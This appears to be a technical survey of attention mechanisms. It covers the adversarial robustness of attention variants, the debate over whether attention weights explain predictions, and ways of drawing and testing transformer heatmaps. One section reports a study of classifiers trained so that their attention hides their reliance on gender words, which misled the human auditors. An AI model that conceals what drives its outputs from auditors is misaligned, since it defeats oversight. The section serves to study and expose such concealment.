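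Average accuracy over many attacks is the wrong measure of robustness, because an attacker needs only one attack to succeed. Akkaya and colleagues report an average over twelve attacks and random noise, which rises from 26.3% for DeiT-S to 33.3% at a target of 50%. By this average, the ranking seems to reverse under attack, and the network with the fewest tokens looks by far the most robust, but its accuracy under MIFGSM is 3.1%.

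At a target of 20%, a single step of FFGSM lowers accuracy more than ten steps of APGD, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. The likely cause is the comparison that decides $g_i$, which, like other hard attention, has no useful gradient. The attack settings may also contribute, because APGD was weaker than FFGSM even on the smallest ordinary DeiT (16.8% accuracy under APGD, 6.6% under FFGSM). The 16.6% accuracy under MIFGSM is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack could well lower it.

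### Why differential attention is more fragile

The designs so far were supposed to improve robustness and seem to have done so a little, or at least not to have harmed it. Differential attention is a counter-case. Ye and colleagues introduced it in 2025 to stop language models from spending attention on irrelevant context. It computes two attention maps from separate queries and keys and subtracts one from the other:

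$$\text{output} = (A_1 - \lambda A_2)\,V$$

The factor $\lambda$ usually starts at 0.8 and changes during training. Anything that appears in both maps mostly cancels, as noise-cancelling headphones remove a sound by adding its opposite. One would expect this to also remove adversarial noise.

*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe et al., 2025) showed why subtracting one attention map from another may make attention more sensitive to perturbations. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.6 in the first map and 0.3 in the second, and the second weight is multiplied by 0.8 before it is subtracted. The combined weight is $0.6 - 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.36$. If a perturbation raises both weights by 0.05, the combined weight rises by only 0.01. If it lowers the first by 0.05 and raises the second by 0.05, the combined weight falls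 by 0.09, nearly twice the change in either map.

For small perturbations in general, the sensitivity depends on the angle $\theta$ between the gradients of the two maps with respect to the input:

$$\|\nabla A\|^2 = \|\nabla A_1\|^2 + \lambda^2\|\nabla A_2\|^2 - 2\lambda\,\|\nabla A_1\|\,\|\nabla A_2\|\cos\theta$$

With gradients of equal size and $\lambda = 0.8$, the combined map is 0.2 times as sensitive as the first map alone if the gradients point the same way, 1.28 times if they are perpendicular, and 1.8 times if they are opposed. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training pushes the gradients towards opposition, because the subtraction sharpens attention best when one map rises where the other falls. They measured the angle between the gradients in trained networks and found that opposed gradients were common, and were the majority in a single-layer transformer.

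The formula compares the combined map with its own first half, which need not be as sensitive as the map of an ordinary transformer. That comparison has to come from experiments. Takahashi and colleagues trained small transformers with and without differential attention and measured how often PGD changed the predicted class. With one layer, the differential version was more vulnerable in every test. With four layers, on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, the difference depended on the budget:

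| Budget, out of 255 | Differential attention | Standard attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 | 28.2% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 38.7% | 38.6% |
| 4 | 63.2% | 64.9% |

The same weakness appeared in CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model. On COCO photographs, the version with differential attention was easier to attack than the original at every budget. On ImageNet, the difference was small.

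On CIFAR-10, differential networks became harder to attack with perturbations of size 1/255 as depth increased, and eventually harder to attack than ordinary networks. The benefit vanished at 4/255. Takahashi and colleagues explain this by noise cancellation that accumulates from layer to layer. Their bound on the growth of a perturbation after $D$ layers is $(\alpha L_{\text{diff}})^D$, where $\alpha$ is the average reduction through cancellation, compared with $L_{\text{std}}^D$ for standard attention. They infer that the two curves cross at some depth. But if the averages are fixed and the bases differ, the two powers are equal only at depth zero. The averages would have to change with depth for the curves to cross later, so the improvement in deep networks still needs an explanation.

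The starting value of $\lambda$ also matters. In the single-layer network, the attack at 1/255 succeeded on 85% of images when $\lambda$ started at 0.8 but on only 41% when it started at 0.5, and the lower value reduced clean accuracy by about one point. Someone using differential attention could try a lower value first. However, the success rate also fell to 50% at 0.9, which the formula doesn't predict. Such large jumps between neighbouring settings call for repeated runs.

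Adversarial training makes differential attention more robust, as it does other networks. Training with a perturbation budget of 1/255 cut the attack's success rate at that budget from 85% to 43%, but lowered clean accuracy from 87% to 74%. Takahashi and colleagues give no matching figures for standard attention, so it is unclear whether differential attention is still more fragile after adversarial training.

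### Attacks adapted to the new formulas

None of these gains was measured against an attack adapted to the new formula. Govindarajan and colleagues ran standard attacks on QUEST and Elliptical attention. Hu and colleagues discuss attacks that target attention directly, but tested SpecFormer with FGSM, PGD, CW and AutoAttack. Akkaya and colleagues ran every attack through the hard selection step.

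The last case is the easiest to fix. During training, Akkaya and colleagues replace the hard comparison with a soft version that does have gradients. An attacker can compute the perturbation with the soft version and apply it to the real network. Until someone tries this, there is little reason to trust the apparent robustness at a target of 20%.

A suitable attack on QUEST would optimise a patch to align its key with as many queries as possible and, in later layers, to lengthen the queries as well. For Elliptical attention, the attack's objective would reward changes to the attention scores, steering the perturbation towards features with large multipliers. The same objective suits SpecFormer, whose penalty makes the scores harder to change but doesn't strictly limit how far they can change.

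Takahashi and colleagues also used only standard attacks, to isolate the effect of the subtraction. This matters less for their main result, because a successful standard attack is enough to prove a weakness, and an adapted one could only make differential attention look worse. But they also found that deeper differential networks resist small perturbations. Like the other claims of robustness, this one needs to be tested with an adapted attack, in this case one that pushes the two maps in opposite directions at every layer.

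## Whether the weights of a single attention layer explain a prediction

People also hope that an attention layer's weights show what a prediction depends on. In 2019, researchers began to dispute this for text classifiers with a recurrent encoder and a single attention layer, which takes a weighted sum of the encoder's output vectors, called states. Transformers with many attention layers have since replaced most of these classifiers, but the question is still easiest to study in the older design, because its last layer receives only the weighted sum.

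### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction. They tested both conditions on classifiers with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent encoder that reads the text forwards and backwards, so each state can contain information from every word.

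They compared the weights with two other measures. The gradient shows how fast the output changes with a word's input, and Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed while calculating it. Deletion removes the word, runs the whole network again and records how much the output changes. For each text they ranked the words by attention weight and by the other measure, and calculated Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. At a τ of 0.37, the rankings agree on just over two thirds of the pairs. These are the average values, with a range where the classes differ:

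| Task | Average words per text | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Deletion, recurrent encoder | Gradient, feedforward encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film sentences (SST) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Business or world news | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
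| Diabetes in hospital notes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anemia in hospital notes | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

With the recurrent encoder, agreement is weak on every task and almost absent for the sports posts. Agreement is much stronger with the feedforward encoder, which computes each word's vector from that word alone. Part of its advantage in the gradient column is built in, because the gradient at a word contains that word's attention weight as a factor when the attention weights are held fixed. Deletion scores have no such built-in link to the weights, and the feedforward encoder's τ for deletion was still about 0.375 higher on average.

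Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients and deletion, but did not treat either as the truth about a network. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of scoring features rests on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A low τ alone is therefore weak evidence against attention. The stronger evidence is that gradients and deletion agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

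Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, even though most words in a long text hardly matter and their ranking is mostly noise. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) instead used Pearson correlation, which depends mainly on the few largest values. On their own recurrent networks, the correlation between weights and gradients was 0.80 for IMDB and 0.72 for the sports posts.

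Jain and Wallace had anticipated the objection. They replied that such noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and deletion, which it evidently didn't. They did allow that attention might agree well with other measures on the top few words, the ones a reader of a heatmap looks at. The Pearson correlations fit that possibility for some tasks, but the correlation was only 0.43 for Amazon reviews and 0.19 for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, so agreement on the top words isn't dependable either.

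### Different weights, same output

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace kept the states fixed and randomly shuffled the weights among them 100 times for each text. In the negative film review whose largest weight was on "waste", the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006. The output also hardly changed for many other texts with one large weight.

They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged. In simplified form, the search for new weights $\tilde\alpha$ is

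$$\max_{\tilde\alpha} \; \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha) - \hat y(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of weights are. It is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights with no overlap. If two words have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, swapping them gives a JSD of 0.37. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. In the film review it moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the network still gave the review a 1% probability of being positive. Jain and Wallace concluded that a heatmap highlighting "waste" is misleading, because the two words cannot both be responsible for the verdict.

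The diabetes notes were an exception, because changing the weights usually changed the output when the network had detected diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these notes almost determine the diagnosis, so the output depends on the states at those words.

### Why the output barely moves

Suppose a review has two words, and the encoder gives them states of 1.00 and 0.98. (Real states are vectors, but single numbers are enough here.) With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and then with the weights swapped, the layer's output is

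$$0.9 \times 1.00 + 0.1 \times 0.98 = 0.998, \qquad 0.1 \times 1.00 + 0.9 \times 0.98 = 0.982$$

Swapping the two weights makes the heatmap highlight the other word but changes the output by only 0.016. A swap changes the output by the difference between the weights times the difference between the states, here 0.8 × 0.02. If the states were 1.00 and 0, the same swap would change the output from 0.9 to 0.1.

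Recurrent encoders can easily produce such similar states. After reading "waste", the network carries the negative signal forward into the state at the next word. Mohankumar and colleagues measured this similarity by averaging the cosine between each state and the mean of all states in the text. A value of 1 would mean that all states point the same way. The averages for their recurrent networks ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across tasks, whereas random vectors of the same size gave 0.02 to 0.30.

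Similar states don't quite prove that the weights are irrelevant, because the last layer could magnify a small difference. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, checked what the last layer makes of each state. Since the attention weights add up to one, the class score is a weighted average of the scores that the individual states would get alone:

$$w \cdot \sum_i a_i h_i + b = \sum_i a_i\,(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

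If nearly every state gets about the same score, then nearly any weights will give the same prediction. Tutek and Šnajder calculated the average probability of the predicted class when all the weight falls on one state. They also shuffled the weights and measured the loss in F1, a score that combines how many positive cases a network finds with how many of its positive verdicts are right:

| Task | Average probability from one state | F1 with trained weights | F1 loss after shuffling, in points |
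| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business or world news | 0.89 | 95.9% | 3.9 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.81 | 90.9% | 14.1 |
| Film sentences | 0.71 | 84.2% | 5.0 |
| Film reviews | 0.63 | 88.3% | 13.4 |
| Type of anemia | 0.57 | 92.4% | 22.4 |

In the news task, a single state is usually enough for a confident prediction, and shuffling the weights has little effect. In the anemia task, most states give a nearly undecided prediction on their own, and the weights matter much more. For the diabetes notes, every change to the weights reduced F1 to zero. The claim that the weights can be changed freely therefore does not hold in general. Engineers can check whether single states are enough in their own classifier by applying its last layer to each state separately, which takes little computation.

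Mixed states also help to explain some odd heatmaps. Mohankumar and colleagues found that punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens in Yelp reviews but received 28.6% of the attention. In Amazon reviews it made up 10.5% and received 34.0%. The state at a full stop can contain a summary of the sentence before it, so it makes sense for the network to give it weight. The weight may correctly show which state the network used, but a reader cannot learn from it which words mattered.

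The weights matter far more in some tasks with two texts. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) found that shuffling the weights lowered accuracy by about 4 points on average when the input was a single text, but by 41 points on SNLI, where the input is a pair of sentences. They argue that attention over a single text acts only as a gate, and that weights are interpretable when the network computes them from two texts.

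The network's design accounts for much of this difference. In their basic SNLI network, the classifier receives only a weighted sum over one sentence, and the other sentence can affect the result only through the weights. Training with equal weights removes the other sentence's influence, and accuracy falls from 75.7% to 33.9%, about what guessing among three classes would give. This shows that the network needs the weights, but not that they rank the words by their influence on the prediction. In Jain and Wallace's tests, the weights agreed with the gradient about as well for SNLI as for most single-text tasks. They agreed with the effects of deleting words better than for most of those tasks, but τ was still only 0.43 to 0.44.

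### Removing states until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether the weights rank the states correctly, regardless of how the states relate to the words. They set some of the weights to zero, rescale the others to add up to one, and check whether the predicted class changes. In "dreadful slow film", removing "dreadful" leaves weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and changes the output from −2.24 to −0.73. Without rescaling, the output would be −0.24, and after many removals the last layer would receive vectors much smaller than any in training.

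They first removed a single state from networks whose last attention layer weights whole sentences. On Yahoo Answers questions from ten topics, removing the state with the highest weight changed the decision in 8.7% of cases where removing a random state did not. The reverse happened in 1.3%, so the highest weight is better than a random guess at finding a state that affects the decision. But across the four datasets, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of texts, even though the networks were typically weighting ten sentences or fewer. One reason could be repetition, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

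Serrano and Smith then removed states one after another until the decision flipped. If the weights rank the states well, removing them from the highest weight down should flip the decision early. They compared this order with a random one, one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and one based on that gradient times the weight.

The attention order was usually faster than the random order but often slower than the gradient order. In every network with an encoder, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. In ten of these 16 networks, the gradient order was faster on more than half of all texts.

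A likely reason is that attention weights have no sign. Take three states whose values count towards a positive verdict:

| State | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |

The output is 0.8, a positive verdict. The attention order removes A first, but A was evidence against the verdict, so the output rises to 3.6. The gradient order first removes B, which has the largest value, and the output falls to −0.57, flipping the decision at once. The weight of A was not wrong, since A strongly affected the output. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their test counts a state as important only if it supports the chosen class.

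This limit doesn't explain another of their results. In networks with a recurrent encoder and one attention layer over all the words, they had to remove a large share of the states before the decision flipped, whichever order they used. These texts often have hundreds of words. The decision flipped much sooner with a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with its close neighbours, and sooner still with no encoder. One would expect this if recurrent encoders spread the evidence over many states.

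Without an encoder, the attention order was also about as good as the gradient order, or better. Dropping the encoder is therefore one way to get more informative weights, but among the networks with a single attention layer, those without an encoder were 3 to 6 points less accurate than those with a recurrent one.

### Objections and a fairer baseline

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, without computing them from those parameters. For an average IMDB review, the search can adjust 179 weights and has to preserve only one output, so its success is unsurprising. The search does not show that any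 single network would produce those weights across a whole dataset.

Their other objection is that a prediction can have more than one explanation. If a review contains both "waste" and "dreadful", either word might justify classifying it as negative, and a heatmap that highlights one is not false just because another heatmap could highlight the other.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. The simplest is to train the same network with equal weights on all states. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 for anemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 for IMDB. It fell by less than 0.01 for the film sentences, the news articles and the sports posts. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and left the news articles and sports posts out of the remaining tests. Jain and Wallace had found the lowest correlations on the sports posts, but the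 correlations on the other tasks were weak too.

To measure how much attention weights vary when nobody is trying to change them, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random seed. The weights stayed similar on the film sentences but differed a lot on hospital notes of patients without diabetes, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for these notes are less remarkable than they seemed. If equally good networks highlight different words in the same note, a heatmap may still be faithful to one network, but it is weak evidence of which words matter for the diagnosis in general.

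### A network trained to attend elsewhere

To answer their own objection about cutting the connection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to imitate the predictions of an ordinary one while using different attention. With $a$ for the new network and $b$ for the original, the training loss for each text is

$$|\hat y_a - \hat y_b| - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The KL divergence is another measure of how different the two sets of weights are, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes them further apart. These are the results for $\lambda = 0.001$:

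| Task | F1, original | F1, new network | Average JSD between the weights | Average change in predicted probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.022 |
| Film sentences | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.038 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.576 | 0.030 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.051 |

For film reviews, a complete network can thus match the original's performance with weights that barely overlap. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They add that the text-by-text search had exaggerated the effect, because it found weights that differed more while changing the output less. The diabetes network lost 0.085 in F1, which again suggests that the weights matter more in that task.

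If a second network makes the same predictions with different attention weights, good predictions alone give no assurance that the weights are faithful. This doesn't prove that the first network's weights are unfaithful, because the two networks have different parameters and may reach the same predictions in different ways.

The remaining test asks whether the weights contain useful information about the words. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simpler network that processes each word separately and cannot see its neighbours. They supplied its attention weights from outside and measured F1:

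| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The network trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent network's weights helped more than the weights the simple network learned itself, and for diabetes they helped a great deal. This is good evidence that ordinary attention weights tend to pick out words that are informative about the class, and so are not arbitrary. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because useful keywords from any other source would also pass the test, even if the recurrent network had never used them.

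The weights from the network trained to attend elsewhere did worse than equal weights on both film tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that such weights are not equally good explanations. But the training objective may be partly responsible. Pruthi and colleagues used the same objective on their biographies and found that it usually pushed all the attention onto one uninformative word, which would make the weights a poor guide for any network.

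Tutek and Šnajder also object that the new network has to copy the original's predictions, including its mistakes, which probably forces it to use similar patterns in the text. A network trained only to classify correctly might have a wider range of possible weights. They add that without knowing which words are relevant, nobody can tell whether a large difference in the weights means a bad explanation or just another good one.

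### Weights that hide a word

Pruthi and colleagues studied a more practical form of manipulation, using a penalty to keep the weight off gender words. Keeping the weight off a few suspicious words is enough to mislead an auditor, and the weights do not have to differ as much as possible from the original ones.

They showed three graduate students the highlights from three recurrent networks that classified people as surgeons or other physicians. All three networks had about 96% accuracy and relied on gender. The students saw 50 predictions from each network, judged for each one whether gender had influenced it, and then rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions:

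| Training | Predictions that students thought gender influenced | Trust in the highlights, from 1 to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's objective | 0% | 1.00 |
| Penalty on gender words | 0% | 2.67 |

Both manipulated networks hid their use of gender completely, but only the highlights produced with the penalty looked trustworthy, because they still fell on sensible words such as "medicine". The study is small. Each student gave one trust rating, so the difference between the averages of 3.00 and 2.67 is a single point from one person. The answers about gender were almost unanimous, though, so the deception is clear.

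Pruthi and colleagues used an easier task to see how the information got past the attention layer. In this task, pronouns alone determine whether a biography is labelled male or female. They trained a recurrent network with the penalty, then set its attention weights on all pronouns to zero. It still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly, so the hidden states of neighbouring words must have contained the answer. The accuracy of a network without an encoder dropped to about 50%.

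That network still used the pronouns without its attention weights showing it, because the vectors of the penalised words grew much longer during training. A weight of 0.01 on a value of 100 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a value of 2. On the surgeon task, the same design cut the share of attention on gender words from 51.4% to 1.3% while accuracy stayed at about 96%, compared with 93.8% for a version trained without those words. So simple encoders don't protect against deliberate manipulation, even though they gave better results in the tests by Jain and Wallace and by Serrano and Smith. An auditor would also have to check the length of the vectors that the weights multiply.

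Hiding a model's reliance on the forbidden words is harder when those words contain most of the evidence. In another task, each film review came with an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, and the penalty applied to attention on any word of the review. The recurrent network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the network was too small to classify the reviews accurately while keeping its attention off them, since the much larger BERT kept its accuracy above 90%.

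### How far the two sides disagree

The results are largely compatible. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that a model can make the same predictions with very different attention weights. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the attention layer might never produce the weights they found, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace want it to show which words were responsible, and they think a network should highlight all plausible reasons if there are several. Wiegreffe and Pinter think one sufficient reason can be enough, at least for someone who only needs a plausible explanation. They agree that anyone looking for the one faithful account of a prediction should be wary of attention weights.

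If a network does worse when all words are weighted equally, the words it weights highly are reasonable candidates for what is informative in a dataset. But the attention weights of a recurrent classifier do not show whether its prediction would change if a particular word were removed. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), neither side of the debate over whether attention explains predictions has definitive theoretical support, so for now each classifier has to be tested individually.

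*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone should use attention as an explanation when saliency methods exist. Deleting a word directly measures its effect on the output for a single prediction. However, deleting one word at a time can miss words that matter. If "waste" and "dreadful" are each enough for a negative verdict, the output changes little unless both are deleted. Deletion is also slower than computing a gradient. Testing every word of a 179-word review takes 180 runs of the network, whereas a gradient takes one run forwards and one backwards.

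## Drawing and checking heatmaps for transformers

Unlike the single-layer classifiers of the 2019 debate, BERT and the image transformer ViT-B produce 144 sets of attention weights for every input, and no single set shows what the prediction depended on. Several procedures can combine these sets into one heatmap, but different procedures often produce conflicting maps, so users also need a way to test them.

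### Why one attention map is not enough

A transformer classifier usually adds a classification token to the input. This token collects information from the other tokens layer by layer, and the network computes the class from its final vector. The simplest heatmap shows the classification token's attention weights in the last layer, averaged over the heads.

Averaging counts all heads equally, although some matter far more than others. Kadem and Zheng review experiments in which researchers switched off BERT's heads one at a time. Most heads contributed little to accuracy, and those with the highest average weights were not necessarily the important ones. In another study they review, heads that put high weights on neighbouring words were among the least important, while some heads with lower weights were essential for handling rare words.

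By the last layer, each token's vector also contains information from many other tokens, as in recurrent classifiers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. In the sentences they examined, the attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer.

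Skip connections, the shortcuts around each layer, let a token keep its own content even if its attention weight on itself is zero.

Finally, attention weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured weights and vector sizes in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT puts very large weights on the separator token, which only marks where a passage ends, so a heatmap of the weights would show it as the most important token in the passage. But the larger the weight on a separator, the smaller its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so separators contributed little to the output. This supports an earlier suggestion that a head puts its weight on the separator when it has nothing to add to the output.

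### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout deals with mixing and skip connections. Let $A_\ell$ be the grid of weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over the heads, with one row for each token's weights. Rollout adds the identity matrix $I$ for the skip connection, halves the sum so that each row still adds up to one, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I), \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A_L \cdots \hat A_2\,\hat A_1$$

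Take two tokens and two layers with the same weights:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0.8\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat A = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.4\\ 0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.44 & 0.56\\ 0.28 & 0.72\end{pmatrix}$$

The first token's weight on itself rises from 0.2 to 0.44. Of the 0.44, $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ stays at the first token through both layers, and $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$ goes to the second token and back. In a real classifier, the heatmap is the classification token's row of the product, laid out over the patches or words.

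The result depends heavily on the assumption that half of each vector comes through the skip connection. If the share were 80%, the first token's weight on itself would be 0.72 instead of 0.44. Instead of assuming this share, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) uses the lengths of the vectors to estimate how much of each token's output comes from the token itself and how much from other tokens. It compares these estimates with rollout's fixed half in 32 language models.

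Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the maximum flow from each input token. A path's strength is its smallest weight, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. In the two-token example, the first token's flow is 0.8 from each input token, so the second token no longer scores slightly higher. Flow is also much slower. By Abnar and Zuidema's count, its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square.

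On the verb task, "Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and ranked the words by the effect on the prediction. The last layer's raw attention weights had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with this ranking, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The advantage nearly vanished in a test of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. This test used gradients for comparison, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout can therefore improve greatly on raw weights in one test and still be a poor guide to which words matter in another.

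### Weights scaled by the value vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues measure the length of what each token actually adds to the output of a head:

$$\|\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)\|, \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is token $i$'s attention weight on token $j$, $W_V$ and $b_V$ produce the value vector, and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix.

In BERT, common words tended to have short vectors. A word's frequency rank correlated at 0.75 with the length of its vector but at only 0.06 with its attention weight. The network thus reduces the influence of words such as "the" in a way the attention weights do not show. Taking vector length into account would also reveal the lengthened gender-word vectors in Pruthi and colleagues' classifiers.

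But a vector's length doesn't measure its direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long vector may point in a direction that later layers don't use. The measure also covers only one layer at a time, so the problem of mixed tokens remains.

### Maps for a particular class

Last-layer weights, rollout, flow and scaled weights are computed from the forward pass without reference to any class. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, each method therefore gives the same map for "dog" as for "cat".

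Gradient-weighted rollout brings in the class. It computes the gradient $\nabla A_\ell$ of one class's score with respect to every attention weight, multiplies each weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. In a common form,

$$\bar A_\ell = I + \text{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A_\ell \odot A_\ell)^+\big], \qquad \text{map} = \bar A_L \cdots \bar A_2\,\bar A_1$$

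A weight of 0.3 with a gradient of −2 counts as zero, because increasing the weight would lower the class score. A weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 3 counts as 0.3. Heads that don't affect the class score have gradients near zero, so they add almost nothing to the average.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, go further and replace the weights in this formula with relevance scores that take the whole network into account. Relevance propagation starts with a score of 1 for the chosen class and passes it back layer by layer. Unit $i$ divides its relevance $R_i$ among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, where $c_{ij}$ is the value of input $j$ times its weight:

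$$R_j = \sum_i R_i\,\frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_k c_{ik}}$$

Chefer and colleagues' version includes only non-negative contributions in the sums. If three inputs contribute 1.2, 0.6 and −1.0 to a unit with a relevance of 1, they receive relevances of 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

Transformers cause two difficulties for this scheme. A skip connection may add 100 and −99 to get 1, and the unrestricted form of the rule then assigns relevances of 100 and −99. Where a layer multiplies two computed grids, as attention does with weights and values, the total relevance is not preserved. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two shares after each such step, which turns 100 and −99 into about 0.503 and 0.497 and keeps the total at 1. With $R_\ell$ for the relevance that reaches the attention weights of layer $\ell$, the final map is

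$$\bar A_\ell = I + \text{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A_\ell \odot R_\ell)^+\big], \qquad C = \bar A_L \cdots \bar A_2\,\bar A_1$$

| Map | What it uses | Layers | Depends on the class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last-layer weights | Weights | Last | No |
| Rollout and flow | Weights | All | No |
| Scaled weights | Weights and value vectors | One at a time | No |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | Weights and gradients | All | Yes |
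| Chefer and colleagues' relevance map | Relevance and gradients | All | Yes |

The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) still describes both single-layer attention and rollout as potentially misleading, because a token can receive high attention without mattering for the final class. This is a good reason not to use them to explain a class, but it doesn't show that the class-specific maps are faithful.

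### Deletion, insertion and baselines

The usual test removes parts of the input in the order given by the map. If the map is right, removing the highest-ranked parts first should quickly lower the predicted probability of class $c$. The deletion score is the area under this curve, so lower is better:

$$\text{Del} = \int_0^1 p\big(c \mid x \text{ without its top fraction } f\big)\,df$$

Suppose an image has four patches and the network gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9. Removing the patches one at a time in one map's order lowers the probability to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, while another map's order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. If the points are joined with straight lines, the areas under the two curves are 0.30 and 0.63, and the first map is better because its area is smaller. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a larger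 area is better.

A score means little without a baseline. Testers should average the scores of several random orders to see what a map with no information would get. A fixed map, such as the average over other images, is also worth testing. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so a map that is always brightest in the centre can beat a random order without depending on the image.

Another check, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the network's trained parameters with random ones and draws the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. Some popular saliency methods failed this check. Passing is only weak evidence that a map is accurate, since a map can change with the parameters and still highlight the wrong places.

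Chefer and colleagues ran a version of the deletion test on ViT-B, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They measured the area under the accuracy curve while removing 10% to 90% of the pixels. They also removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, where accuracy should stay high, and measured how well each map overlapped with the labelled object on 4,276 other images:

| Map | Highest-ranked removed first (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked removed first (higher is better) | Overlap with the object |
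| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last-layer weights | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4% |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 | 40.8% |
| Older relevance propagation | 41.9 | 43.5 | 32.9% |
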